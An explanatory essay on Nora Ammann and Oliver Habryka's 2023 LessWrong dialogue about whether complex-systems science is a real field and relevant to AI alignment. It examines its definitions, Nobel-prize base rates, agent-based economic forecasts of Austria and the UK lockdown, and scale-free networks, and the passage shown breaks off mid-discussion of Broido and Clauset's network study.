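# Nora Ammann and Oliver Habryka's 2023 debate on complex-systems research and AI alignment

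## The dialogue and the positions the two speakers started from

On 2 December 2023, Nora Ammann and Oliver Habryka published a written dialogue on LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence. The dialogue, listed under Ammann's name as *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, is about whether the study of complex systems is a field of science and whether it helps with AI alignment. Habryka suspected that complex-systems thinking is usually a trap. Ammann, who has a background in it, conceded part of his case and disputed the rest. This account is based on the dialogue's opening turns and the reader comments beneath it, which quote some later lines.

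Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. In an interview with Nathan Labenz that same month, The Cognitive Revolution's *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, Ammann said that developers are building ever more capable systems and people are giving those systems ever more consequential decisions, but nobody has worked out how to make them reliably do what we want. She found this combination alarming, and left open why reliability is so hard to achieve.

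### Complex systems and the Santa Fe Institute

A complex system has many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to derive from the individual parts. A traffic jam is one example. Suppose a driver on a crowded motorway brakes a little too hard. The driver behind reacts late and brakes harder, and this continues down the line until somebody stops. Cars then leave the front of the queue one at a time while others join the back. If each stationary car takes up seven metres of road, including the gap, and each driver pulls away two seconds after the car ahead, the front of the queue moves backwards at about 13 kilometres an hour. As long as new cars arrive fast enough at the back, the jam survives and travels backwards, even though every car in it only moves forwards. After a while it contains none of the cars that started it. An engineer couldn't learn the jam's speed by taking one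 of the cars apart, because the speed depends on the spacing and delay between cars.

Complex-systems science, also called complexity science, applies a common set of mathematical and computational methods to systems like this one in physics, biology, economics and elsewhere. *What complexity science and simulation have to offer*, an introduction for readers in the effective altruism movement, presents computer simulation as one of the field's main methods. To study the motorway, a researcher might write an agent-based model, a simulation in which each car follows a rule (drive faster when the gap ahead is wide, slower when it is narrow), and then observe how the traffic behaves as a whole. When there are few cars on the road, the slowdown from a tap on the brakes dies out, but past a certain density it grows into a jam. An abrupt change like this, when some quantity crosses a threshold,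 is called a phase transition, a term physicists first used for changes such as water freezing.

The Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico is the institution most closely identified with this work. A group of scientists, many of them from the nearby Los Alamos laboratory, founded it in 1984. Its president, David Krakauer, groups the field's foundations under entropy, evolution, dynamics and computation, according to Middlebrooks (2025), in *David Krakauer reflects on the foundations and future of complexity science*. Entropy here is roughly a measure of disorder or missing information, and dynamics is the mathematics of how a system changes over time. Krakauer told Middlebrooks that he began by asking what makes someone a neuroscientist, a particle physicist or a complexity scientist, and found the question difficult to answer. Holme (2021), in *What complexity science is, and why*, similarly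 remarks on how much effort goes into defining the field in its books and articles, often with a disclaimer attached.

### The speakers and the format

Ammann co-founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) and had led it since 2021. Her Foresight Institute biography, *Nora Ammann*, describes its aim as researching the parallels between intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems to help build safe AI. In practice PIBBSS recruits people, and its main programme in 2023 was a three-month summer fellowship that paired researchers, mostly at PhD level, from sciences such as ecology and neuroscience with alignment researchers. A newer programme supported more experienced affiliates for longer.

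Ammann was also a research affiliate of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University in Prague. According to *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024), the group's co-founder Jan Kulveit works on the mathematics of systems made up of both humans and AIs. The subject of the dialogue was therefore part of the group's name and of PIBBSS's founding idea. Ammann later gave up the directorship of PIBBSS, announcing in *New Executive Team & Board* that she was joining the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, and would stay on PIBBSS's board.

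Habryka ran Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, and had also worked on grants at the Long-Term Future Fund (*Filan Cabinet Podcast with Oliver Habryka*). Grantmakers must decide whether to fund a line of research before seeing its results, and several of his opening remarks read like rules of thumb for making that decision.

LessWrong had opened its dialogue format to all users only that autumn, with a post called *Announcing Dialogues*, after about ten trial dialogues. In a LessWrong dialogue, a few invited people write to one another in turns in a shared editor. They can watch each other type but cannot change each other's words without consent. Once they publish, anyone can comment underneath, and the participants can add more turns. In advice he supplied for the announcement, Habryka suggested that people who know their partner well begin by summarizing a disagreement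 they have already had. He did so here, writing that he and Ammann had talked about complex systems a few times before, that he was still confused, and that he wanted a better written record of what each of them thought.

Ammann and Habryka typed these first positions quickly to a colleague and hedged them accordingly. The statements are therefore weaker evidence of their views than finished arguments would be.

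### What Habryka claimed

Habryka began by describing how he had several times spent long hours trying to understand what some complex-systems researchers meant, only to conclude that they "weren't really saying anything". He named the Santa Fe Institute's output and the work of Simon DeDeo, who applies tools such as information theory to social and historical data, and he linked two of DeDeo's papers. This is one reader's experience, and it would be stronger evidence if other competent outsiders read a fair sample of the field, chosen by someone other than a critic, and also found nothing in it. If they could instead state what a given paper had found and name an observation that would have proved the paper wrong, his experience would be weaker evidence.

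Habryka then suggested why such emptiness might be common. In his view, groups make intellectual progress when they share a language and a method, which let them advance in small steps. Researchers can settle empirical questions by experiment and statistical analysis, and logical questions by proof. Anyone who accepts the method has to accept the result, and the next researcher can build on it. Habryka thought that much interdisciplinary work starts without a shared method. A biologist and an economist discussing "adaptation", for example, may each keep their own meaning of the word, since nothing in the discussion requires either to change it.

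Part of this claim is about science in general and part is about complex-systems science. One could check the general part by looking at whether other disciplines progressed faster once they had agreed on how to settle disputes. For complex-systems science, one could look for disputes that its researchers had resolved and for results that later work had depended on.

Habryka next compared research ability to general intelligence. When psychologists give a large group many different mental tests, the scores correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold, which they summarise with a single statistical factor, *g*, for general intelligence. Habryka held that research is similar. People need some common methodological ground to talk to each other, but beyond that most of the variation in how much they can contribute to a problem comes from how smart, competent and knowledgeable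 they are in general. He wrote that expertise is usually overvalued. He added that he had lately become less sure of this, though it remained a strong prior, a belief held before seeing the particular evidence.

As an example, Habryka said that it is "not that rare" for researchers to win Nobel prizes in two fields. A commenter objected that only two people had won in two different sciences, against 739 science prizes. In fact, by 2023 only Marie Curie had done so (Linus Pauling's second prize was for peace). Habryka agreed that his sentence was misleading but maintained that the rate was far above the base rate, and that other kinds of achievement show the correlation across disciplines more clearly. He has a point about the rate, since one double winner among about 700 prizes is far more than an ordinary scientist's chance of winning at all would predict. But Curie won both prizes for work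 on radioactivity, so her case is weak evidence about what happens when an able person moves to an unrelated subject.

Better evidence would come from following researchers who change fields and comparing them with equally able people who stay in theirs. The relative importance of ability and expertise also depends on the population studied. Suppose that a person's contribution is the sum of general ability and relevant expertise, that the two are independent, and that in the general population ability has a variance of 4 and expertise a variance of 1. Ability then accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in people's contributions. Among candidates whom universities have already selected for ability, its variance might be only 1. If the variance of expertise is still 1, each accounts for half. These numbers are invented, but in a case like this Habryka could be right about people in general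 and still underrate expertise among applicants to a research fellowship.

Habryka's last point was about PIBBSS, Ammann's programme. Much interdisciplinary work, including some of the motivation he saw behind PIBBSS, seemed to him to rest on valuing intellectual diversity more than he would. He said this was not a point about complex systems as such. It follows fairly directly from his previous claim, because if general ability matters most, a programme that selects for unusual backgrounds will sometimes pass over a stronger candidate with an ordinary background.

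In her interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann gave her fullest explanation of why she values diversity. Science normally advances by testing ideas on the thing under study. The AI systems that worry her most do not exist yet, and trial and error on them could be dangerous once they do, so researchers have to reason from stand-ins. Some use today's machine-learning systems, assuming that future ones will resemble them. Others use an idealised rational agent, assuming that very capable systems will come close to it. PIBBSS adds brains, organisms and economies, which already produce intelligent behaviour. Ammann said that any of these stand-ins can mislead, but that researchers should be more confident where several agree.

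This argument is about coverage, and Habryka's remark about talent does not really answer it. It does have a weakness, because agreement between stand-ins is informative only to the extent that they go wrong for different reasons. A brain and a neural network may suggest the same conclusion because people designed neural networks with the brain in mind. The strongest evidence would be a record of cases in which an outsider's training led to a result that alignment researchers had missed and could use. Ammann did not claim to have many such cases. She said that none of the experiments she had seen on language models interacting with each other had yet changed her views much.

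### What Ammann replied

Ammann began by saying that she would not defend complex-systems research "as a scientific field as such", and she agreed that people do bad or rather hollow work under the label. She accepted one of Habryka's examples, the first of the two DeDeo papers, which struck her as applying an attractive method to some arbitrary phenomenon without a larger idea of what there was to understand.

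After this the two positions are closer than they look. Habryka had said that complex-systems thinking is *usually* a trap, and Ammann was speaking for its better examples. If nine papers in ten lacked substance and the tenth was excellent, both of them would be right. They would still disagree about whether a newcomer can recognise the tenth paper without reading the other nine, and whether it is worth the effort once found. A blind assessment could help answer the first question by having readers from outside the field grade papers whose later fate is already known.

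Ammann did disagree about method, arguing that the better complex-systems research has enough shared method to benefit from the error correction Habryka had described. The field grew out of physics, network science and dynamical systems theory. Its founders' main step was to define it by a set of methods, whereas biology, chemistry and economics are each defined by a subject. The premise is that applying the same methods to different kinds of systems will lead to an understanding of principles that hold across all of them.

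Much depends on that premise. Ammann needs to show that researchers can learn something about markets from studying traffic or magnets that market data alone would not have shown as soon. It isn't enough that physicists and economists can both run an agent-based model, since that shows only that they share a tool. In a later turn that a commenter quoted, Habryka said that he liked the move and that he too thought of fields as united more by methodology than by subject. He added that perhaps he just lacked "a coherent pointer" to the methodology of complex-systems people. By then he was asking to see the method, which is a milder complaint than saying that none exists.

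Ammann's other positive claim was that a complex-systems approach is typically better at accounting for environment–agent interaction, the two-way influence between an agent and its surroundings. She had in mind an error she called naive reductionism. A researcher can soundly hold the environment fixed to see which differences inside a system produce which differences in behaviour, but then wrongly conclude that everything driving the behaviour lies inside the system, forgetting that the experiment kept the environment from varying.

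Motorway traffic shows how this happens. If a hundred drivers take turns in a simulator, each behind a lead car that follows the same script, some will brake early and some late. The differences must come entirely from the drivers, since nothing else changed. On a real road, each driver's braking is part of the next driver's surroundings, and with enough cars a jam can form even among people who would all have driven well in the simulator. Someone who saw only the simulator results could easily conclude that bad drivers cause jams.

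To test the claim, an experimenter would vary the agents while holding the surroundings fixed, then vary the surroundings while holding the agents fixed, and then let the two act on each other. If the third arrangement produced behaviour that the experimenter could not have predicted from the first two, the interaction itself would be affecting the behaviour. Ammann's claim is comparative, so to vindicate it, complex-systems science would also have to do better on the same problem than control engineers and game theorists, who also study agents that respond to their surroundings.

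For AI, the practical question is how well testing a model in isolation predicts what it will do in use. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann asked how much a system's capabilities change when it moves from an artificial sandbox to a world full of things to act on. She also wanted an equivalent of interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, for groups of interacting AI systems and people. She thought researchers were extremely far from having one. They have to simplify an interaction to make it tractable, and in doing so they may remove what they set out to understand.

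## Whether complex-systems science is a single field

Habryka's doubt about shared method amounts to an argument for expecting complex-systems research to stall. The research is interdisciplinary, and much interdisciplinary work lacks the shared method that steady progress needs.

Habryka spoke only of "a lot of" interdisciplinary work, so his argument applies to complex-systems science only if that field is among the cases with no shared method. And it requires researchers to agree only on what would count against a particular claim. The scientists who worked out the structure of DNA in the early 1950s, for example, had trained in physics, chemistry and biology and had no general method in common. But they agreed that a model of the molecule had to fit the X-ray evidence and the known chemistry, and James Watson and Francis Crick dropped their first, three-stranded model because it didn't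 fit.

Ammann replied that the better work shares enough method, and that its methods mark the field's boundary. Habryka could not say what those methods were, but lists of them exist. The standard textbook is *Introduction to the Theory of Complex Systems* (2018), by Stefan Thurner, Rudolf Hanel and Peter Klimek of the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna. The Hub's description of the book mentions path-dependent random processes, the dynamics of networks, scaling, and tools from statistical mechanics and information theory. Holme remarks in *Surviving the complexity winter* (2024) that the usual syllabus and skills were already in place in Hermann Haken's *Synergetics* in 1981. A syllabus that has lasted forty years is decent evidence of a common training, though people with the same training may still disagree about when a claim has failed.

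### Formulas across the sciences

A commenter challenged Habryka's remark that methods unite fields by citing a friend's study, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2023. The friend examined whether particular kinds of mathematics belong to particular subjects. He collected 383,961 preprints from 2019 and 2020 in physics, mathematics, computer science and the life sciences, and compared their topics by their distinctive words. He then extracted about 1.7 million formulas. Software broke each formula into pieces, each recording a symbol and its position (an *n* under a fraction bar, for instance), and learned which pieces tend to occur in similar surroundings. Two formulas counted as similar if their pieces were similar on average. For each of 500,000 formulas, he found the five most similar ones and checked how close in topic the articles containing them were.

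If every subject had its own mathematics, those articles would nearly always have matched in topic. They matched better than randomly chosen articles, but not drastically, and the strong matches were mostly in a few small clusters. The commenter concluded that Habryka should probably stop thinking of fields as united by method, in which case a field defined by its methods would be something new.

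Habryka answered that the study didn't show much. He said its measure was something like comparing equations character by character. He thought this had almost certainly caused the result, since the study had mostly failed to find structure of any kind. The commenter replied that the measure was coarse but not too coarse to pick out a general trend, and asked what Habryka had meant by "united around methodology".

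Habryka undersold the measure, which accounted for structure and grouped recognisable formulas together, such as versions of Bayes' theorem. But his worry is fair, because a noisy measure and a real mixing of methods would both produce weak matches. Mathematicians could distinguish the two by labelling a few hundred formulas by method and counting how often a formula's nearest neighbours share its label. The sample also left out chemistry and most of the social sciences, where complex-systems researchers do much of their work. And formulas are only part of what Habryka meant by method, since a physicist and an economist can write down the same equation and disagree about which observation would refute it.

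### Physics applied to new objects

Another commenter thought that good complex-systems science is often just the physics way of thinking, applied to complex systems. Physics has traditionally expanded towards the very small, the very large and the very energetic. But understanding the building blocks of matter isn't enough to predict what many of them will do together, so physics can also expand towards complex systems. Physicists who studied these systems kept finding mathematics that applies to many of them, including the theory of phase transitions and renormalization, a technique for finding which small-scale details still matter at larger scales. In the commenter's view, the field keeps a separate name largely because physics departments are unsure what to do with a colleague who studies markets instead of electrons. The commenter accepted that this view implies nobody can show what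 complex-systems science contributes beyond the physics of unusual systems.

Holovatch, Kenna and Thurner (2016), one of whom co-wrote the textbook, take a similar view in *Complex systems*. They propose studying cities, societies and evolving texts by extending ideas from statistical physics, the theory of how properties such as temperature arise from huge numbers of particles. They also write that the field most needs progress in its methods and concepts, which is slightly at odds with defining the field by its methods.

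Habryka can use the physics account to work out where to look for the methods, but it doesn't establish whether the error correction of physics carries over when other fields use its mathematics.

### How researchers in Vienna work

*Living in Complexity* (Feliciangeli, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, studied the Complexity Science Hub through documents, interviews and observation of its talks. One interviewee who had worked on electrons recalled that they could walk to the next office, describe a finding and have colleagues test it by experiment. The interviewee said this isn't possible when studying society.

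None of the interviewees defined complexity precisely or called themselves a complexity scientist. But one said that everyone who works on complex systems shares a set of methods and viewpoints, and described the field as a method rather than an object of inquiry, which is very close to Ammann's position.

The methods are almost all quantitative. Experiments are rare because the systems are too big and too entangled, and some interviewees also avoided forecasts, preferring to build scenarios. One said that the rigour comes from the simulations, as it comes from demonstration in mathematics. Habryka's argument has some force here, because a simulation shows what would follow from a set of rules but not whether the world follows them. If two researchers have different models in which public opinion splits into hostile camps, rerunning the models won't show which is right. The researchers need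 an observation that fits one model and not the other. The textbook presents a more hopeful view, in which computers make up for history happening only once by supplying artificial histories that are "statistically equivalent copies". But the copies are equivalent only if the model is right, which is usually the point in dispute.

An interviewee gave an example of how things go wrong. Economists have long known that trade between two countries depends on their sizes and the distance between them, and they estimate it with a simple method. A physicist finds the method stupid and builds a very complicated model that reaches the same conclusions. The economists dismiss the model because it contains nothing new. This is close to what Habryka predicted, but it is one person's rough account of a pattern, and the thesis is based on a few interviews at one institute.

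Li Vigni, a sociologist of science, is harsher, calling the unity of complexity science "highly questionable" and arguing that the Santa Fe Institute failed to establish a new discipline, even though its vocabulary of tipping points and emergence spread widely. There is some evidence for unity. Krakauer told Middlebrooks that the institute had asked the community for the papers most typical of the field, and that the suggestions were surprisingly concentrated. The resulting collection has just under 90 papers in four volumes. However, the people the institute asked may agree with each other more than the field at large does.

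### General ability and the Nobel prizes

The physicist who remodels trade also bears on Habryka's premise that general ability matters most and that expertise is overvalued. An interviewee in Vienna admitted to sometimes modelling a topic without fully engaging with decades of earlier research, and saw this as a fault. Habryka cites researchers with Nobel prizes in two fields as evidence, but the only example is Marie Curie, who won in physics in 1903 and later in chemistry, according to DW's *Nobel Prize records*.

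The 739 science prizes that his critic counted are individual winners, since by 2023 the committees had awarded the six Nobel prizes, including literature and peace, a total of only 621 times, often to two or three people at once. One in 739 is about 0.14 per cent.

Whether that is far above the base rate, as Habryka maintained, depends on how many scientists could have won. If the 739 awards had been given at random among *N* scientists, each pair of awards would have one chance in *N* of going to the same person. There are about 273,000 pairs, of which about 199,000 join two different sciences (counting economics as a science). The expected number of people winning in two sciences would be 0.2 if *N* is one million, so a single case would not be very surprising. It would be 0.02 if *N* is ten million, making a single case a one-in-fifty event. Several million researchers are working today,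 so the larger figure is probably closer to the truth and Habryka's reply is more or less right.

Yet if no one had won two prizes, that would hardly have been evidence against his view, because most laureates spend decades on the subject that wins them the first. Double wins are too rare for their presence or absence to be much evidence about ability.

### Two definitions

Krakauer thinks subject matter, rather than methods, should define the field's boundaries. He told Middlebrooks that books which confuse complexity with its methods "drove me nuts". Linear algebra is essential to quantum mechanics, he said, but it isn't an answer to what quantum mechanics is. He therefore disagrees with Ammann on this point, although Ammann pointed readers to an interview with him.

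Holme found that published definitions of a complex system agree fairly well. Herbert Simon wrote in 1962 of many parts interacting "in a nonsimple way", and authors almost sixty years later wrote nearly the same. But this definition depends on what counts as nonsimple. The textbook and Krakauer both try to be more exact.

The textbook defines complex systems as co-evolving multilayer networks. Each element *i* has a state, σᵢ, and Mᵢⱼ is the link between elements *i* and *j*. If one leaves out an index that distinguishes several kinds of link, the definition comes down to two equations:

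dσᵢ/dt ~ F(Mᵢⱼ, σⱼ)

dMᵢⱼ/dt ~ G(Mᵢⱼ, σⱼ)

In the first, an element's state changes at a rate that depends on its links and on the states of the elements it is linked to. In the second, the links change at a rate that depends on the same things. For example, a bank's state is its capital, and its links are its loans to other banks. A bank that loses money calls in its loans, which weakens the borrowers, who call in theirs. According to the textbook, interactions rarely change over time in physics. Two electrons, for instance, repel each other by the same law regardless of their history.

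Garrett Baker (2024), in *On Complexity Science*, complained that the equations seem to describe any dynamical system. He is nearly right, because F and G can be any functions. The equations hold for almost any system whose variables change according to their present values, once some variables are called states and the rest links. Even a system with fixed links satisfies them, with G equal to zero. The book adds further properties, such as non-linearity and path dependence, but Feliciangeli still judged that the definition covers virtually anything outside a laboratory set-up. The definition would exclude much only if it required that G is never zero.

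In the podcast episode *David Krakauer on Complexity, Agency, and Information*, Krakauer defined complex systems by purpose. He said they "internally encode the world in which they live", as a microbe's genome, a brain and a computer all do. A ball rolling down a hill obeys an equation of motion but keeps no record of the hill, whereas an organism that adapts keeps a record of its surroundings and continues to update it. Krakauer excluded galaxies and hurricanes because he doesn't consider self-organisation enough. This surprised his host, the physicist Sean Carroll, who is part-time faculty at the Santa Fe Institute and thought of hurricanes as a standard example. The institute, which is also Krakauer's, doesn't apply his definition consistently. Its announcement of the textbook listed spin glasses, a kind of disordered magnet, alongside ant colonies and economies, although it is hard to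 see how a magnet encodes the world around it.

### A hurricane, a market and a language model

A meteorologist can model a hurricane by following parcels of air. Each parcel's neighbours keep changing in ways that depend on the wind, so the links co-evolve with the states and the hurricane meets the textbook's definition. Another meteorologist can divide the sky into fixed boxes. Each box always exchanges air with the same neighbours under the same laws, so the links are constant and the hurricane doesn't meet the definition. Both models are good, so even with a non-zero G, whether a system meets the definition depends more on how it is described than on the system itself.

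Krakauer's rule excludes the hurricane, but "encode" needs a somewhat more precise definition. A hurricane's strength carries a little information about how warm the sea beneath it has been, and the layers of mud on a lake bed record past climates in detail. Krakauer's fuller account of adaptation deals with this, because the system it describes gathers information and uses it to find its way around, whereas mud doesn't use the information it records.

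A market meets both criteria. Traders' holdings and their choice of trading partners change together, and each trader has expectations about a market that consists largely of other people's expectations.

A language model is harder to classify. During training, the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons change in response to the neurons' activity, and the activity changes in turn, as the textbook definition requires. Developers usually freeze those strengths before releasing the model, which makes G zero. But the model's attention mechanism recalculates for each text how strongly one word affects the processing of another. If those weightings count as links, the frozen model is still complex.

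A language model probably qualifies under Krakauer's rule, since he counts computers and the model uses stored information about its training text to choose each next word. It is less clear that the model has a purpose. In *Complex Systems View of Large-Scale AI systems*, Irina Rish pointed out that the neurons of even a larval zebrafish never stop sending messages, unlike today's transformers, the type of network behind most language models. She thought the lack of such inner activity makes the models much less capable of doing things on their own, though she called this just an opinion. Software that runs a model in a loop as an agent supplies some of this activity, so there may be a stronger case that the agent has a purpose than that the model alone does.

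James Ladyman and Karoline Wiesner suggest a way to avoid deciding whether the hurricane counts as a complex system. According to Brunson, who interviewed them, their book *What Is a Complex System?* (2020) sorts the features people usually cite into truisms, conditions for complexity, and products of complexity. One could then treat the encoding of a world as a product that some complex systems have and hurricanes lack.

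### Whether self-reference is central

Krakauer argued more broadly that researchers in this field "have to theorize about theorizers". The parts of the systems they study have ideas of their own, so any theory of such a system must cover those ideas. This explained to Baker why a textbook that had seemed unfocused covered economics, neuroscience, chemistry and seven other subjects. Each subject supplied mathematics or data on how particles would interact if they could think.

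A commenter under the post objected that thinking was irrelevant. It can be very hard to predict whether eddies will form when two fluids meet, even though fluids have no theories. People are often easy to predict. For example, John Doe will quit if his employer stops paying him. The commenter suspected that the real subject was difficulty. Baker replied that there is no reason to expect hard problems in chemistry and sociology to have the same solutions, unless what makes them hard is agency or some shared piece of unsolved mathematics, such as chaos. The commenter agreed that difficulty was not a full answer either.

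The two examples count against the idea that thinking parts always make a system harder to predict, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that self-reference raises a special problem. John Doe is predictable because his decision doesn't depend on anyone's forecast of it. But when the radio predicts a jam on the motorway, some drivers take another road, and the jam may never form. To predict the traffic, the forecaster has to allow for the effect of the forecast.

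Commenting on the dialogue, the person who favoured the physics account wrote that the conversation had drifted into self-reference, which they considered neither the core idea of complex systems nor a crux for anything in particular. Another participant replied that self-reference is quite central in the Krakauer interview, and that this doesn't sound like applying physics to other topics.

The choice affects Habryka's argument. If the field is physics applied to new objects, it has a method, and the difficulty is testing its results without experiments. If it is the study of theorisers, its method is still partly undeveloped. Krakauer told Carroll that theorisers require a "new epistemology", meaning new standards for what counts as knowledge, but he did not accept that the field therefore lacks an agreed core. When Carroll asked whether the field was still closer to Galileo than to Newton,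 Krakauer said that thermodynamics, control theory, natural selection and formal logic, which had all emerged by about 1870, together made a paradigm.

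## The field's record in economics and network science

Ammann held that complex-systems researchers share enough method to correct each other's errors. If so, after forty years they should be able to point to predictions that came true and mistakes they caught. Commenters on the dialogue suggested two places to look. One recommended the pandemic research of Doyne Farmer, who trained as a physicist and models economies. Another mentioned Albert-László Barabási, also a physicist, who became famous for studying the internet and other real networks.

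### What complexity economics changes

Many central banks use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. Complexity economists relax three assumptions that these models usually make. The first is that people have rational expectations, meaning that their forecasts use all the information available to them and aren't systematically wrong. The second is that one representative household can stand in for all the others. The third is that prices keep the economy in equilibrium, where everyone's plans are compatible.

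If 5 per cent of workers lose their jobs, a representative household loses 5 per cent of its wages and spends a little less. In an economy of separate households, most keep their wages, but a few lose almost all of theirs. Those few may stop paying rent, and their landlords may then miss payments to a bank. Hommes and Poledna (2026), in *Forecasting economic crises*, add that economists typically solve DSGE models by approximating them with straight lines near a steady state, which suppresses the feedback loops that produce crises.

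The contrast is less sharp than it used to be. Poledna, Miess and colleagues acknowledge in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023) that DSGE modellers have been adding financial troubles, people who learn from experience and households that differ. But the DSGE model that economists normally use as a forecasting benchmark still resembles one from 2007.

### Forecasting the Austrian economy

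Poledna and colleagues built an agent-based model of Austria with 64 industries, in which every person and company in the country has a simulated counterpart. To make a forecast, they first set the model to match the real economy in a chosen quarter, including its GDP and the size of each industry. The agents then predict output and inflation with a simple rule: next quarter's value is a constant plus a multiple of this quarter's. They estimate the constant and the multiplier from past data. The program adds random shocks. Households, firms and banks act on rules of thumb, some of which depend on these predictions, and search for trading partners in markets where they may not find one. At the end of the quarter, the program updates everyone's accounts and adds up what they produced to get GDP, then starts the next quarter. Because chance affects each run, the modellers repeat the simulation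 hundreds of times.

They compared the results with those of a DSGE model and several statistical models that forecast economic series from their past values. They measured accuracy by root mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, and concluded that the agent-based model can compete with the others. In the working paper, *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (2020), Poledna, Miess and Hommes had made the stronger claim that the model could "in the long run significantly outperform" them. The journal version left that claim out. By then the team included Katrin Rabitsch, who had co-written the work on which their DSGE benchmark was based. Whatever the reason for the change, it is a good sign for the error correction Ammann described.

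These forecasts were out-of-sample, meaning the model received data only up to the chosen quarter. But the modellers were working years later, when the outcomes were already known. Even careful modellers who try several designs may keep the one that happens to fit those outcomes.

Poledna and others made one forecast in advance. In a 2020 policy brief, cited in *COVID-Town* (2020), they wrote that Austria's recovery from the pandemic could take up to three years. This was a weak test, since any faster recovery would also have fitted the forecast. The journal article describes its pandemic results as closely in line with those of Austria's main forecasting institutions, so even a successful forecast would not have been evidence that the agent-based model was better than theirs.

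### Forecasting the British lockdown

The British forecast was a better test. Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021), in *In and out of lockdown*, with Farmer among the authors, describe a model that divides the economy into 55 industries and advances one day at a time. Each industry has one firm, and a single household does all the consuming, so this is not an agent-based model in the full sense. It does drop equilibrium and replaces optimisation with rules of thumb. Each day, an industry produces the smallest of three amounts:

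output = min(what its workers can make, what its stock of inputs allows, what customers have ordered)

The second amount was hard to estimate. The strictest standard approach assumes that a firm needs all its inputs in fixed proportions. Steel companies buy restaurant meals, presumably for canteens and clients, so under this assumption closing restaurants would stop steel production. A common alternative lets firms substitute inputs so freely that a steelworks could replace iron with restaurant meals. The team instead asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could do without for two months, and assumed that only shortages of the important ones would halt production.

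For the lockdown, they estimated what share of each industry's workers could work from home and what share had essential jobs. If 40 per cent can work from home and half the jobs are essential, 30 per cent of the workers are idle (0.6 × 0.5). The model then traced the lost production to customers and the lost orders to suppliers.

The team released its forecast on 21 May 2020, just over halfway through the second quarter and before there were official output figures for any part of it. It predicted that UK GDP that quarter would be 21.5 per cent below its level at the end of 2019. The first official estimate was a fall of 22.1 per cent. The median forecast from a group of institutions and financial firms was 16.6 per cent, and the Bank of England's was 30 per cent.

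An error of 0.6 points is impressive, but it was that small partly because errors cancelled out. For individual industries the original forecast missed by 14 points on average, and even the revised model did badly on car making and air travel. Pichler and colleagues later examined how much of their accuracy was luck. They found that the original set-up predicted total output about as well as any they devised with hindsight, but that the result depended on balancing the severity of the shock against the rigidity of production. A severe shock combined with the strictest production rule made almost the whole modelled economy collapse, while a small shock with easy substitution produced far too mild a recession.

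The original forecast also used a list of essential industries based on Italy's, although Britain had ordered fewer industries to close. Many British factories and building sites were allowed to stay open but struggled with social distancing, a problem the original shocks left out. The stricter Italian list may have accidentally made up for this. One good, partly lucky forecast is evidence for the model, but it would take several more to show that the approach is reliable.

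### Too many parameters

The commenter who recommended Farmer's work admitted that agent-based models are hard to get right because they have so many degrees of freedom. Economists call this problem the "wilderness of bounded rationality". Agents can fall short of perfect rationality in any number of ways, and a modeller who can choose among them and then adjust dozens of numbers can match almost any past data but still predict new data badly.

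Poledna and colleagues respond by leaving little freedom to adjust their model. They take parameters directly from national accounts, censuses and similar records, give agents simple rules, and judge the model by its forecasts instead of its fit to the past. Others tune their parameters but test the model on data not used for tuning. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024), which extends the Austrian model to 38 countries, presents Austrian forecasts for 2015 to 2018 from a model tuned on data that end in 2010. The tuned model forecast consumption well, but neither it nor the original model could predict investment.

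Jaraiz (2026) takes a more radical approach in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*. His model has about 2,000 agents and no statistically estimated parameters. Nearly all its data come from one table per country and year, showing what each industry buys from the others. Firms appear where demand goes unmet and disappear when their money runs out. The model's forecasts of Austrian growth over nine years had an average error of 1.22 percentage points. In the five years without a crisis, the average error was 0.42 points, compared with 0.48 for the best professional forecaster. However, the forecasts were too high by an average of 3.7 points for Germany and 2.76 for France.

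These were again forecasts of years already past, and nobody can know in advance which years will be free of crises. Although the model has no estimated parameters, Jaraiz still had to choose some values. For example, he fixed the size of monthly price changes at half a per cent and had firms aim for stocks worth two and a half months of sales. But he used the same values for every country, so he could not have adjusted them to improve the German forecast. He attributes the accuracy more to the information in the table than to the agents' behaviour. If he is right, a simpler calculation from the same table might be as accurate.

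The broad reviews are favourable. By Jaraiz's account, a ninety-page survey by Robert Axtell and Farmer in 2025 documents how agent-based modelling grew from a niche curiosity into a serious quantitative tool. Farmer is not a neutral judge, but other people are building on the work. Jaraiz mentions a Bank of Canada model and a Bank of Italy software package that both follow the Austrian model. These projects meet the requirement in Habryka's account of progress that later researchers be able to build on earlier results.

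### Scale-free networks

Network science began with a much bolder claim. In 1999, Barabási and Réka Albert reported that in three real networks, the share of nodes with *k* links falls as a power of *k*:

P(k) ∝ k^−γ

If γ is 3, nodes with 20 links are an eighth as common as nodes with 10, and nodes with 2,000 links are an eighth as common as nodes with 1,000. The ratio is the same at every size, so Barabási and Albert called such networks scale-free. In Barabási's simulations with 5,000 nodes, no node had as many as 20 links when links joined nodes at random, while the scale-free networks had hubs with hundreds. He and Albert explained the hubs by preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links.

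They said that the pattern held "independent of the system and the identity of its constituents" (quoted in Holme 2019, *Rare and everywhere*). This is very close to the premise Ammann attributed to the field's founders, that the same methods will reveal principles common to very different systems. Physicists had reason to hope for such principles, since power laws had already played a key part in the theory of phase transitions. The pattern also had practical consequences. If the exponent γ is between 2 and 3, the variance in the number of links grows without limit as the network grows, and in an infinitely large network of this kind, even a barely contagious disease can spread widely.

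For years, researchers often identified power laws by plotting data on logarithmic axes and judging by eye whether the points formed a straight line. *Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2019) tested for power laws in 928 networks from biology, technology, transport, information and social life. Many of these networks yield more than one list of link counts. A network of web pages, for instance, has separate counts for incoming, outgoing and total links. For each list, Broido and Clauset found the cut-off above which a power law fitted best, checked whether the fit was statistically plausible, and compared it with four other curves. They then graded each network. The grades overlap, so the shares of networks in each grade add up to more than 100 per cent.

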